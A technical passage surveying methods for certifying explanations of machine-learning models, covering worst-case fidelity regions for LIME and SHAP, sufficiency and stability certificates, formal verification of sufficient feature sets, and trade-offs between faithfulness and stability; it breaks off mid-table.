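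The bound approaches 1 exponentially fast as Q grows, but only if F is not too small. If violations fill one millionth of the region, 10,000 uniform samples will include one about 1% of the time. Finding one 99% of the time would take 4.6 million samples. The user doesn't know F, because it depends on the worst fidelity in the region, which the search is meant to find. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the lower tail of a smooth curve fitted to the sampled fidelities.

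### A test with a known answer

To check the half-widths, Dhurandhar and colleagues built a function for which they knew the correct half-width. Near the input, the function adds up all d features, while the explanation gives each feature a slope of 0.75 instead of 1. The error is a quarter of the sum's absolute value, so at a tolerance of 0.25 that absolute value can be at most 1. In a cube of half-width w, the error is largest at a corner where the sum is dw, so the correct half-width is 1/d.

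With 10,000 queries in 10,000 dimensions, the three strategies returned half-widths of 0.000089, 0.000091 and 0.000094, close to the correct 0.0001. Uniform sampling took 5 seconds, and the adaptive strategy took 88 seconds. A general-purpose optimiser adapted for comparison returned 0.000093 after 73 minutes.

These results look better than they are. In a cube twice as wide as the correct one, the sum of 10,000 uniformly drawn features has a standard deviation of 0.012. A violation needs a sum above 1, or 87 standard deviations, so random sampling would never find one. The half-width would have to be about 0.0045, 45 times the correct value, before we would expect one violation among 10,000 uniform samples. Clustered sampling hardly helps, because its centres are also random points and the noise around them is small.

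The accuracy probably comes from how Ecertify sets its upper limit after a violation. Any cube that contains the violating point must fail, so the point's largest distance from the input along any feature is a valid limit. Ecertify instead uses the smallest of the point's distances along each feature that exceeds the half-width of the last cube to pass. The smallest of d distances drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 1/(d + 1), so a search that started at a half-width of 1 would end up near 1/d after its first violation, almost regardless of the model. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the largest or the average distance, all three strategies overestimated the half-width in high dimensions, which fits this account. For a function whose correct half-width was 0.1/d, the same search could easily certify a cube ten times too wide.

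The estimates of F are also unreliable here. With ε = 0.01, Dhurandhar and colleagues report a bound of 1.000 for 1,000 uniform samples in ten dimensions. F can be calculated for this function because only points very close to two opposite corners come within ε of the worst fidelity. At the correct half-width, these points fill about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube, so the true bound is below one in a billion. The fitted curve extrapolates into a tail that contains no samples. Dhurandhar and colleagues also give a bound from extreme value theory that does not need F, though it is exact only as Q grows without limit. For 10,000 uniform samples, this bound is 0.32 in ten dimensions and 0.07 in 10,000 dimensions.

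### What a clean sample does prove

Uniform samples without a violation do support a weaker claim, about volume. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, look for regions in which the explanation is within tolerance on at least a share ρ of the volume, with confidence 1 − δ. If more than 1 − ρ of the region were in violation, M independent samples would all pass with probability below ρ^M. It is therefore enough for

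M = log δ / log ρ

samples to pass, rounded up. For 99% of the volume with 99% confidence, M is 459, whatever the model and the number of features.

The same calculation applies to Ecertify's uniform strategy. If we split an error probability of 1% over ten rounds, 10,000 clean samples per round show that violations fill less than 0.07% of the certified cube. An issuer can defend that claim, but it doesn't cover every input, as the original problem requires. The remaining 0.07% can matter a lot because inputs that differ from the original input in only one or two features take up no volume in a cube with three or more features, and people often ask about those changes.

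Havasi and colleagues also replace the cube with a box that has a separate interval for each feature. This helps when the explanation is accurate for some features but not others. In the two-feature model, the occlusion attribution (1, 0) corresponds to e(z) = z₁, which leaves out feature 2. At a tolerance of 0.1, the largest cube has a half-width of 0.10. A box can keep feature 2 within 0.10 of zero while feature 1 takes any of its possible values. The reader can see from the narrow interval that feature 2 matters.

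Finding the largest box is the hard part. Havasi and colleagues proved that in the worst case the number of model evaluations grows at least as fast as the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm finds a large box, though not necessarily the largest. It starts with a separate interval for each feature, merges small groups of features, and tests each candidate on fresh samples.

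### Trust regions for LIME and SHAP

Dhurandhar and colleagues also ran Ecertify on real models. They used neural networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 photographs, and boosted decision trees for two tabular datasets, HELOC (credit applications with 23 features) and Arrhythmia (heart records with 195). For each dataset, they certified LIME and SHAP explanations of five typical examples at a tolerance of 0.25. As the budget grew, the three strategies and the optimiser mostly converged to similar half-widths, and the strategies were much faster than the optimiser. The correct half-widths are unknown, and the agreement is weak evidence that the results are correct because all the methods use the same rule for the upper limit.

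The tolerance is also loose for outputs between 0 and 1. An explanation that predicts a probability of 0.4 where the model gives 0.6 would pass, even though the two values are on opposite sides of 0.5.

LIME's trust regions were typically much wider than SHAP's, but Dhurandhar and colleagues do not conclude that LIME is better, because the comparison depends on the tolerance. SHAP usually reproduces the model's output exactly at the input but loses accuracy quickly away from it, while LIME is less accurate at the input but stays within tolerance farther from it. For one credit application, LIME had a fidelity of 0.87 at the input and a wide trust region. For another, its fidelity at the input was below 0.75, so it had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

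The two-feature model shows how a small change in tolerance can reverse such a ranking. LIME without bins, fitted with σ = 0.5, gives feature 2 a slope of 0.61 instead of the gradient's 1:

| Tolerance | Half-width for the gradient | Half-width for LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.97 |

LIME's error rises to 0.119 at a distance of 0.46 and then falls, because its line crosses the model's curve again farther out. Its trust region therefore extends past that distance at a tolerance of 0.12 but not at 0.11. Comparisons of explanation methods by trust region size should report several tolerances.

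A wide trust region could also save computation, since one explanation might serve for every input inside it. On HELOC, Dhurandhar and colleagues covered the training data with about a tenth as many LIME explanations as there were applications, and saved 80% of the model queries. But they counted an application as covered if the top 60% of its features, as ranked by LIME, fell within the region, even if the rest did not. When they required the top 80%, the explanations covered almost no applications besides their own. Most of the reused explanations were therefore applied outside their certified cubes. Their measured fidelity still averaged above 0.75, but the certificates don't guarantee it.

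They also recomputed LIME for applications inside the region, and the new explanations shared on average 85% of their top five features with the certified explanation, compared with 77% for applications outside it. The difference is modest, and a fidelity certificate does not guarantee any difference.

### A guaranteed region without sampling

If the model has a known Lipschitz constant L, part of the trust region needs no queries. Dhurandhar and colleagues assume that the explanation is linear, with slopes α, and exact at the input. When the input moves by a distance r, the model's output changes by at most Lr and the explanation's by at most ‖α‖r. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, so the gap between them is at most (‖α‖ + L)r. It stays within the tolerance up to an l2 distance of

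R = t / (‖α‖ + L).

Ecertify can start from a cube of half-width R/√d, which fits inside this ball. The constant L must hold throughout the ball, but decision trees have no such constant because their output jumps. Dhurandhar and colleagues therefore could not use this starting point for the models they trained on HELOC and Arrhythmia.

For a constant explanation, α is zero. If the tolerance also equals the margin, the formula becomes M/L, the margin certificate for two classes. In the two-feature model, this again gives 0.707.

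The formula is very loose for explanations that do describe the model. With the gradient as the explanation, ‖α‖ and L are both √2, so a tolerance of 0.1 gives a radius of 0.035, while the true radius is 0.54. The constant explanation e(z) = 1 gets 0.071, twice as much as the gradient, although its true radius is only about 0.07. The formula treats the explanation's slope only as a source of error, even though the slope is what lets the explanation follow the model.

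Tighter bounds give the same explanation a larger certified radius. The difference s − e has its own Lipschitz constant, which is 2 here and gives a radius of 0.05. A curvature bound gives a much larger radius. If the gradient's Lipschitz constant is K, a tangent's error at distance r is at most Kr²/2, so the error stays within t up to a radius of √(2t/K).

| Bound for the gradient explanation, t = 0.1 | l2 radius |
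|---|---|
| Slopes of model and explanation added | 0.035 |
| Slope of their difference | 0.05 |
| Curvature, K = 2 everywhere | 0.316 |
| Curvature, recomputed inside the ball | 0.38 |
| True value | 0.54 |

The curvature radius's advantage grows as the tolerance shrinks. Dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the first radius by 100 but the curvature radius only by 10. The curvature formula applies only to explanations that are tangents, which excludes SHAP and most LIME fits, and it requires the model to have a finite K. For a smooth model with a known K, it is the obvious choice. For a ReLU network, a verifier will usually certify a larger region than the first radius does, but it takes more computation.

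### Worst-case and average fidelity

Most work on fidelity uses averages instead. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) describes the standard measure, neighbourhood fidelity, which is the squared difference between the explanation and the model, averaged over points drawn around each input and over inputs. The paper also points out that as a model becomes more complex, linear explanations can match it only in smaller neighbourhoods. Trust regions shrink in the same way. Changing the second term of the two-feature model to 0.005 sin(200x₂) reduces the half-width of the same explanation's trust region from 0.54 to 0.10 at a tolerance of 0.1.

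The average error is much easier to estimate than the maximum, and it limits how common large errors can be. If the mean squared difference is 0.0001, the explanation can be off by more than 0.1 on at most 1% of the sampled neighbourhood. But the average does not show where those larger errors are.

An explanation's error may well be larger near the input than over the region as a whole. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then fitted a logistic regression as a simple surrogate around each of 50 inputs near the decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094, about twice as large, within a distance of 0.3 of the input. This inner disc has little effect on the overall figure, which is a weighted average,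 because the normal distribution Burger used gives the disc only 4.4% of the weight.

Burger also compared each surrogate with a constant prediction, which is useful because a constant can easily match a model that hardly varies. On a scale where 0 means no better than the constant and 1 means perfect agreement with the model, the surrogates averaged 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 near the input.

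Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found a similar failure on inputs that matter particularly to readers. If an explanation attributes a loan approval to income and debt, readers may naturally expect the model to treat other applicants with the same income and debt alike. They measure how often this expectation is wrong. They convert all features to yes/no values, coded as +1 and −1, and consider random inputs z for which the explanation e gives the same output as for the explained input x. The relevance error is the average of ¼(s(z) − s(x))² over these inputs, where s is the model. For a classifier that outputs −1 or +1, this is the probability that the model assigns z to a different class from x. The fidelity error is the average of ¼(e(z) − s(z))² over the whole neighbourhood.

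The two errors are related if the explanation reproduces the model's output exactly at x. For every z in the group that the explanation treats like x, e(z) then equals s(x), so the two errors measure the same difference. The fidelity error is therefore at least the relevance error times the group's probability. If the explanation uses k features and each feature keeps its original value with probability q, that group has a probability of at least q^k. This gives

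relevance error ≤ fidelity error / q^k.

The main experiments use five features and q = 0.73, which makes the factor 4.8. A small fidelity error therefore guarantees a small relevance error, but only if the explanation is exact at the input.

LIME's were not. Koriche and colleagues tested it on neural networks for 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each, and it missed the model's own output at x in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, it was off by more than half the distance between the two class labels. They compared LIME with the best explanations their solver found among those that used the same number of features and were exact at x. LIME had the lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets, yet its relevance error was higher on 15 and tied on the other. The table shows two of the classification datasets:

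| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, exact at x | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, exact at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Nomao | 0.190 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.225 |

On Nomao, the model gave a different label to about 40% of the inputs that LIME's explanation treated like the original. Results varied a lot between inputs, so the individual figures are rough, but the direction hardly varied between datasets. Even with 100,000 samples, LIME had a higher relevance error than the exact explanations had with 100 on the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size.

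A worst-case certificate rules out this failure within its region. If the explanation is exact at x and within t of the model everywhere in the cube, then the model's score for any input in the cube that the explanation scores the same as x is within t of its score for x. If the explanation is not exact at x, the model's two scores can differ by up to 2t.

The cube also includes inputs that cannot occur. In an experiment on census data, Burger found that about 73% of the points generated by adding normal noise broke physical constraints, such as capital gains being at least zero. Similarly, in the cube around a person with no capital gains or losses, three-quarters of the volume has a negative value for at least one of the two. A single bad match at an impossible input shrinks the certified region, even though it could not affect any real person. Where such constraints are known, the issuer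 should search only the possible part of the cube and state the constraints in the certificate.

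## Certifying that the highlighted features are enough for the prediction

Many explanations only highlight some features, such as a quarter of the patches in a photograph, without giving a formula to run on other inputs. Readers naturally assume that those features were enough for the prediction. A sufficiency certificate guarantees this in one of two senses: the class stays the same either when someone hides the other features and then puts some of them back, or when the other features take new values.

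*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example of how the assumption can fail. A Vision Transformer labelled a photograph "goldfish" with 98.7% confidence. Given only the quarter of the patches that SHAP ranked highest, it still labelled the photograph "goldfish", with 95.9% confidence. Adding back one more patch changed the label to "axolotl", a kind of salamander, with 55.1% confidence.

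### Hard and soft stability

Let α be the set of selected features. The masked input keeps the features in α and sets all the others to a baseline, usually zero. An explanation has hard stability with radius r if adding any set of at most r hidden features to α leaves the model's predicted class unchanged. Soft stability is measured by the stability rate τᵣ, the share of these sets (including the empty set) that leave the class unchanged. Hard stability means that τᵣ = 1.

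Both definitions compare against the class the model gives the masked input, not the class it gives the original. An explanation can therefore be perfectly stable even if those two classes differ. Xue and colleagues call agreement between them "consistency". A certificate should include consistency, which takes one run of the model to check.

For small r, anyone can check hard stability directly. Suppose an explanation selects 49 of an image's 196 patches. There are 147 ways to add one hidden patch, 10,731 ways to add two and 518,665 ways to add three. Running the model on every single addition and every pair is feasible, and it shows whether the explanation is hard stable at r = 2 for the original model, without any assumptions. For larger r, there are soon too many additions to test.

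### Smoothing by dropping features

Xue and colleagues change the model so that they can certify hard stability without trying every addition. Their multiplicative smoothing keeps each feature with probability λ, sets it to zero otherwise, and averages the base classifier's class probabilities over these random masks. Gaussian noise would not work because it would partly reveal the features the explanation should hide.

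The smoothed classifier has Lipschitz constant λ with respect to the number of features added or removed. To see why, take two masked inputs that differ in k features and apply the same random mask to both. They look different to the base classifier only if the random mask keeps at least one of the k features, which happens with probability at most λk. Otherwise the outputs are identical. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most λk. By the margin certificate, with distance measured in features, the class therefore holds for up to

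r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

added features, rounded down, where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes on the masked input. If p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05 and λ = 1/4, then r is 1.7, which certifies one added feature.

The proof does not require the random masks to include each feature independently. Xue and colleagues therefore build a set of only 64 masks in which each feature still appears with frequency λ. Averaging over all 64 gives the smoothed output exactly, so the certificate has no sampling error.

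The radius can never exceed 1/(2λ), so λ must be at most 1/2 to certify even one added feature. Smaller values allow larger radii but leave the base classifier with very few features. Xue and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches. With 16 selected and λ = 1/8, the base classifier receives two patches at a time on average, and the radius is still at most 4.

Xue and colleagues fine-tuned every model on masked inputs. Accuracy still fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50, a convolutional network. The Vision Transformer and the language model RoBERTa lost less accuracy. Xue and colleagues describe the loss as small, but Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call the same trade-off severe.

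The certified radii are also conservative. In a test on 250 images, an attack often failed to change the class even when it could add up to half of the patches. For radii this small, exhaustive checking is a serious alternative. With 48 hidden patches, there are only 1,176 ways to add one or two, and checking them all gives an exact answer for the model people actually use.

Xue and colleagues offer a second certificate, which covers removing up to r features outside the explanation from the full image. Its radii were larger because the classifier receives more of the image. But its formula uses p₁ and p₂ for the full image, so the radius does not depend on the explanation, and a random selection of patches would have the same one. The second certificate certifies the classifier's tolerance of missing patches and should not be presented as evidence for a particular explanation.

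### Estimating the stability rate

Jin and colleagues leave the model alone and estimate the stability rate by sampling. They draw N additions uniformly at random from all those of up to r features, run the model on each, and record the share that keep the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, this estimate is within ε of τᵣ with probability at least 1 − δ if

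N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1 this is log(20)/0.02 = 149.8, so 150 samples are enough for any model and any number of features. An observed rate of 0.85 then puts the true rate between 0.75 and 0.95, with 90% confidence. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Their second result is for the case in which every sampled addition keeps the class. It requires

N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε),

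which for the same parameters is 21.9, or 22 samples. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but the name promises too much. The formula is the one that Havasi and colleagues use for the volume of a region. Here too it only limits the share of violations, to 10% with 90% confidence, and does not rule them out. In the example with 147 hidden patches and r = 3, there are 529,544 possible additions, and nearly 53,000 of them could change the class without contradicting the certificate.

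Their experiments used 150 samples for both certificates. If all 150 pass, the second formula limits violations to 1.5%, which is better but still not zero. Ruling out a single bad addition with 90% confidence would take about 1.2 million random samples. Checking every addition once would take less than half as many runs.

The goldfish shows why this matters. Suppose that one particular hidden patch changes the class whenever someone adds it, and that nothing else does:

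| Radius | Share of additions with the bad patch | Chance that 22 samples miss it | Chance that 150 samples miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 86% | 36% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 64% | 5% |

At radius 1, trying each of the 147 patches in turn would be certain to find it, with fewer runs than the 150 samples.

Uniform sampling also concentrates on the largest additions. At r = 3, about 98% of the samples add exactly three patches, so the rate contains almost no information about adding only one. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, estimating a separate rate for each number of added features and reporting the lowest. That seems better for a certificate.

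### Which explanations are stable

Jin and colleagues compared explanations from LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, a boundary-based gradient method called MFABA, and random selection. Each explanation consisted of the top 25% of features. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 short texts from TweetEval, a collection of tweet classification tasks. In the texts, each token (a word or part of a word) was a feature.

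On the image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, followed by the gradient-based methods, and all beat random selection. On RoBERTa, the methods' stability rates were hard to distinguish. Individual explanations could still be fragile. LIME's explanation for a photograph of a loggerhead turtle was hard-stable only up to two added patches, and adding three could change the class to "coral reef". For another photograph, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same patches but had clearly different stability rates at radius 2, so a few patches can account for most of the difference in stability.

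The sampled certificates remained informative at radii far beyond the limit of 1/(2λ), and Jin and colleagues conclude that they are stronger than smoothing certificates. The two kinds of certificate guarantee different things, however. A smoothing certificate covers every addition up to its radius, but only for a smoothed model, which is usually less accurate. A sampled certificate applies to the original model and allows some violations. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate may be insufficient when the stakes are high, because it is statistical and does not cover an adversary who picks the worst addition.

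They also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, generally raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Their theorem shows that smoothing shrinks a bound on the share of violations by a factor of λ, provided the distance to the decision boundary stays the same. But smoothing can shrink that distance too, so the case for mild smoothing rests on the experiments. For example, if each class score is just a sum over the visible features, smoothing multiplies all the scores by λ, so neither the predictions nor the stability rate changes.

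### Proving sufficiency for all values of the other features

Masking tests only two values for each hidden feature, its own and the baseline. Under a stricter definition from logic, a set of features S is a sufficient explanation if fixing those features at their input values guarantees the class *whatever values the others take*, either in their whole domain or within a ball around the input. Researchers also call this an abductive explanation.

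In the two-feature model s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5 sin(2x₂), feature 1 is sufficient at (1, 0) over the whole domain, because with x₁ fixed at 1 the score is at least 0.5 for any x₂. Feature 2 is not sufficient, because with x₂ fixed at 0 the score is x₁, which can be negative.

Sufficiency over a whole domain that contains the baseline implies both consistency and hard stability at every radius, because the proof covers every masked input. Sufficiency in a small ball implies neither property, since setting a pixel to zero usually moves the input well outside the ball.

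A verifier can check whether a proposed set S is sufficient by running its usual robustness query with the features in S held fixed. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) treats ordinary robustness as the case in which S is empty. A proof of sufficiency is therefore a prediction certificate with some features fixed, and every method for certifying predictions can also prove sufficiency. For the two-feature model, the margin certificate at (1, 0) has a radius of 0.707. With feature 1 fixed, the score's slope is at most 1 and the radius rises to 1.

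Because of this connection, a reader who takes a sufficient explanation as the evidence for the class will misread it. In the l-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0), the prediction is robust, so the smallest sufficient explanation is the empty set, which gives no reason for the prediction. At radius 0.6 the prediction is no longer robust, but freezing either feature restores the guarantee. Feature 2 alone is then a sufficient explanation, even though its value is 0 and removing it changes nothing. It is included because moving it could help overturn the prediction.

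### Finding a small sufficient set

The set of all features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time. It frees a feature if the verifier can prove that the class still holds, and otherwise keeps it fixed for good. With a complete verifier, the result is minimal, meaning that freeing any one of the remaining features would break the guarantee.

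The explanation depends on the order in which the search tests the features. At radius 0.6 in the two-feature model, the search frees whichever feature it tests first and leaves the other as the explanation. It can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass, because here each feature passes on its own, but with both free the model gives the corner (0.4, −0.6) the other class.

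This takes one verifier query per feature, or 784 for a handwritten digit, and each query is NP-complete for a ReLU network. A minimal set also need not be the smallest. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives two explanations of the same prediction that differ in size, although freeing any further feature in either could make the output negative. Finding a smallest set is harder still. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which roughly means that even if the verifier answered instantly, searching the exponentially many sets would remain as hard as an NP-complete problem.

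Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike and bounding the error this introduces. Any set of features that is sufficient for the reduced network is then sufficient for the original. If a proof fails, they check whether the counterexample also changes the original network's prediction. If it does not, they split some of the merged neurons and try again. In their worked example, merging three neurons gives the two classes score ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the proof fails. Merging only two gives ranges of 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which do not overlap, so the proof succeeds.

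The table shows the average time per image and how often two faster, sampling-based methods, Anchors and SIS, returned a sufficient set.

| Data | Original network | With merged neurons | Anchors sufficient | SIS sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.5 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 25% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 3% | 0% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 17% | 6% |

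### How far the proofs scale

Boumazouza and colleagues free many features at once. Their verifier computes a linear upper bound on how far each other class's score could exceed the predicted class's score, and this bound splits into a separate worst-case contribution from each feature. A batch of features is safe to free if, for every other class, its contributions add up to less than the available margin. Choosing the largest such batch is a knapsack problem, which they solve approximately by taking the features with the smallest contributions first.

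They then repeat the process with tighter bounds, which assume that at most m further features vary. The published pseudocode can free m + 1 features, one more than the bounds cover, so implementations need to correct this limit. On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, the method took 7.4 seconds per image and left 322 features fixed, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features for VeriX+, the leading exact tool.

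The largest network tested was ResNet-2B, a compact residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers, on which the exact tools ran out of time or memory. The repeated search took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics processor and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The reported average for the complete procedure is only 241, even though its extra step can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images. Freeing 241 pixels leaves 783 in the explanation, which makes it of little use to a reader. The guarantee is also narrow, because it covers changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 in the free pixels.

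*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) lets features range over their whole domain and produces a formula instead of a list. For the two-feature model, the formula could be x₁ > 0.5, which guarantees the positive class without fixing x₁ at a single value. Formulas can also express relations between features.

To make this feasible for deeper networks, Kolárik and colleagues fix chosen ReLU units as on or off, whichever they are at the input. This removes most of the cases a solver would have to consider. The explanation includes the conditions under which those units stay in that state, so it remains valid for the original network. On networks that predict heart-attack risk, the earlier method never finished beyond four layers. The new one handled image classifiers with up to 14 layers of 50 units each,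 though some versions timed out on the deeper ones. The formulas can take up megabytes, so people need other software to visualise them. They leave convolutional networks to future work.

None of this is close to the transformers that Xue and Jin and their colleagues tested. For those, the practical options are exhaustive checks of small additions and sampled stability rates, both of which depend on masking.

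### What a masked input means to the model

A masking test relies on the model treating a hidden feature as missing, but most classifiers have no way to represent a missing pixel. They receive a patch of zeros instead, a pattern that may never have appeared in their training data.

Xue and colleagues' own examples raise this doubt. For one chest X-ray, a classifier gave pneumonia a probability of 25.5%. It gave 29.6% when shown only the quarter of the patches that SHAP ranked highest, and 50.1% when one more patch was added. The complete X-ray also contains that patch, but the probability for it is about half as high. The patch may look like pneumonia but be outweighed by the rest of the X-ray, or the classifier may be reacting to the edges of the mask. A stability test can't distinguish these explanations for either the X-ray or the goldfish.

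The choice of baseline can also change whether a feature appears sufficient. At (1, 0) in the two-feature model, replacing feature 1 with a baseline of 0.5 leaves the score positive, so feature 2 appears sufficient, but with a baseline of −0.5 it doesn't. Jin and colleagues list this sensitivity to the masking strategy as a limitation, along with the choice to keep exactly the top 25% of features.

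Training a model on masked inputs makes them more familiar to it. Jin and colleagues suggest that transformers lose accuracy more gradually under masking because their training already involves it. But fine-tuning produces a different model, and the certificate applies only to the fine-tuned one.

Three controls take little enough compute to run every time. The first is to hide every feature. A classifier has to return some class even for a blank image, and if this is the class in question, then a selection of no features at all is consistent. The second is to test random selections of the same size, as Jin and colleagues did, since a high stability rate means little if random patches do equally well. The third is to fill the hidden patches in several ways, for example with zeros, a blur and pieces of other photographs, and report the lowest rate. At 150 runs per filling, this still takes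 far less compute than any of the proofs.

Logical proofs don't need a baseline, but they still require choosing how far the hidden features can vary. Within a small ball, these features barely change, so the proof doesn't show whether the prediction could do without them. If they can vary over the whole domain, the class must hold even when the hidden pixels are pure noise, and a set of pixels that is enough for every real photograph could fail that test.

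## What one certificate does not say about the other

Stability is easiest to certify for an explainer that ignores the model. If it returns the same attribution for every input, its Lipschitz constant is 0 and its certified radius is unlimited, however small a change in the attribution the user will accept. Every stability certification method described so far would give it a perfect result, because the top features never change, every pixel keeps its label, and no two features swap places.

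Yeh and colleagues describe the problem in terms of max-sensitivity, the largest distance between the explanation at an input and the explanation at any other point in a ball around that input. A stability certificate is an upper bound on max-sensitivity. They argue that anyone who lowers max-sensitivity should also check a measure of faithfulness.

### Stability from the model and stability from smoothing

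Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model already has robust explanations. They also proved that combining a fragile model with a kernel, a weighting function for averaging over nearby inputs, makes its explanations strictly more robust but can make them less faithful, at least for SmoothGrad. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network designs supported both results.

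Whether a robust model has stable explanations depends on what "robust" means. If it means only that nearby inputs get the same class, gradients can still change a great deal inside a certified ball. Gradient explanations are stable if the gradient changes slowly, and SHAP explanations are stable if the model's score changes slowly. Explanations that are stable for these reasons lose no faithfulness, because nobody has altered them to make them stable. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes that all findings in the literature tie the robustness of explanations directly to that of the model. That conclusion is too strong, since robust training barely stabilised the gradient maps in Levine and colleagues' test on handwritten digits.

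The two-feature model s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.5 sin(2x₂) has gradient (1, 1) at the input (1, 0). SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation σ gives (1, e^(−2σ²)) there, and its attributions never change by more than 2e^(−2σ²) per unit of distance between inputs. As σ grows, feature 2's score and the rate of change both shrink towards zero, and SmoothGrad approaches an explainer that returns (1, 0) for every input.

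If faithfulness means closeness to the original gradient, any smoothing of this model reduces it. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to closeness to the gradient when the perturbations are normal and explanations are compared by straight-line distance. By that measure, no method can avoid the trade-off between faithfulness and stability. A perfectly faithful explanation equals the gradient at every input. To be perfectly stable as well, it must be the same at every input, so the gradient must be constant and the model linear.

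Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, bounded both sides of the trade-off for SmoothGrad. They use "stability" differently, to mean how little the map changes when one training example changes. They describe their stability bound as improving by a factor of 1/σ, but in the theorem that factor is raised to the power 1/(βc + 1), where β limits the curvature of the training loss and c sets the size of the training steps. If βc is 1, doubling σ improves the bound by a factor of only 1.4. Their other bound shows that the smoothed map is at most Λσ√m away from the original, where m is the number of features and Λ depends on the network's weights. This bound grows with σ, but that doesn't prove that the distance itself grows. In the two-feature model, the distance at (1, 0) does grow, but it levels off at 1.

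Ye and Farnia also trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same test photograph. The two networks' SmoothGrad maps were much more alike than their plain gradient maps, but the SmoothGrad maps looked quite different from the plain gradient maps.

Yeh and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2019. They found that moderate smoothing usually lowers both max-sensitivity and infidelity, which is the average squared error when an attribution is used to predict how the score will respond to a change in the input. On handwritten digits, though, infidelity first fell and then rose as the smoothing radius grew.

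These results are compatible because infidelity depends on the size of the changes that the attribution has to predict. The table gives the infidelity of several explanations of the two-feature model at (1, 0), for normally distributed changes to both features with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5:

| Explanation | Attribution at (1, 0) | Largest change per unit of distance | Infidelity, changes of 0.1 | Infidelity, changes of 0.5 |
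|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.000006 | 0.055 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.25 | (1, 0.88) | 1.76 | 0.0001 | 0.035 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | (1, 0.61) | 1.21 | 0.0014 | 0.016 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | (1, 0.14) | 0.27 | 0.0071 | 0.072 |
| Constant | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.108 |

For small changes, the gradient is the most faithful explanation in the table, and each increase in smoothing reduces faithfulness. For large changes, smoothing improves faithfulness until σ reaches 0.5, the size of the changes, and then reduces it. Faithfulness peaks there because, for normally distributed changes, the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is SmoothGrad with the same standard deviation, whatever the model. Someone who issues a certificate for a smoothed explanation can therefore justify the smoothing by stating the size of change that the explanation should predict. Smoothing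 beyond that size to get a larger certified radius makes the explanation less faithful by both measures.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the sharp transitions of ReLU networks, whose predictions sometimes depend on individual pixels. Methods that smooth the explanation in effect explain a surrogate model, and Mehrpanah and colleagues define and measure the "explanation gap" between the surrogate and the network. They also penalise rapid variation in the network itself, which is more promising for certification because a smoother network's explanations need less smoothing.

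How much faithfulness to give up also depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people audited models for compliance better with faithful explanations, but answered what-if questions better with robust ones. They suggest setting the balance explicitly by minimising a weighted sum of the losses for each property. SmoothGrad has only one adjustable setting, and they found that changing it can affect faithfulness and robustness in unintuitive ways.

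### Criteria that disagree about the same explanation

Infidelity already gives different answers for different sizes of change, and other criteria disagree with it more fundamentally. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four yes/no features that shows how far apart they can be. Its score is 20 when all four features are present, and removing any one of them lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. The table compares three attributions for this prediction:

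| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Score with only the top two kept (higher is better) | Drop in score with the top two removed (higher is better) |
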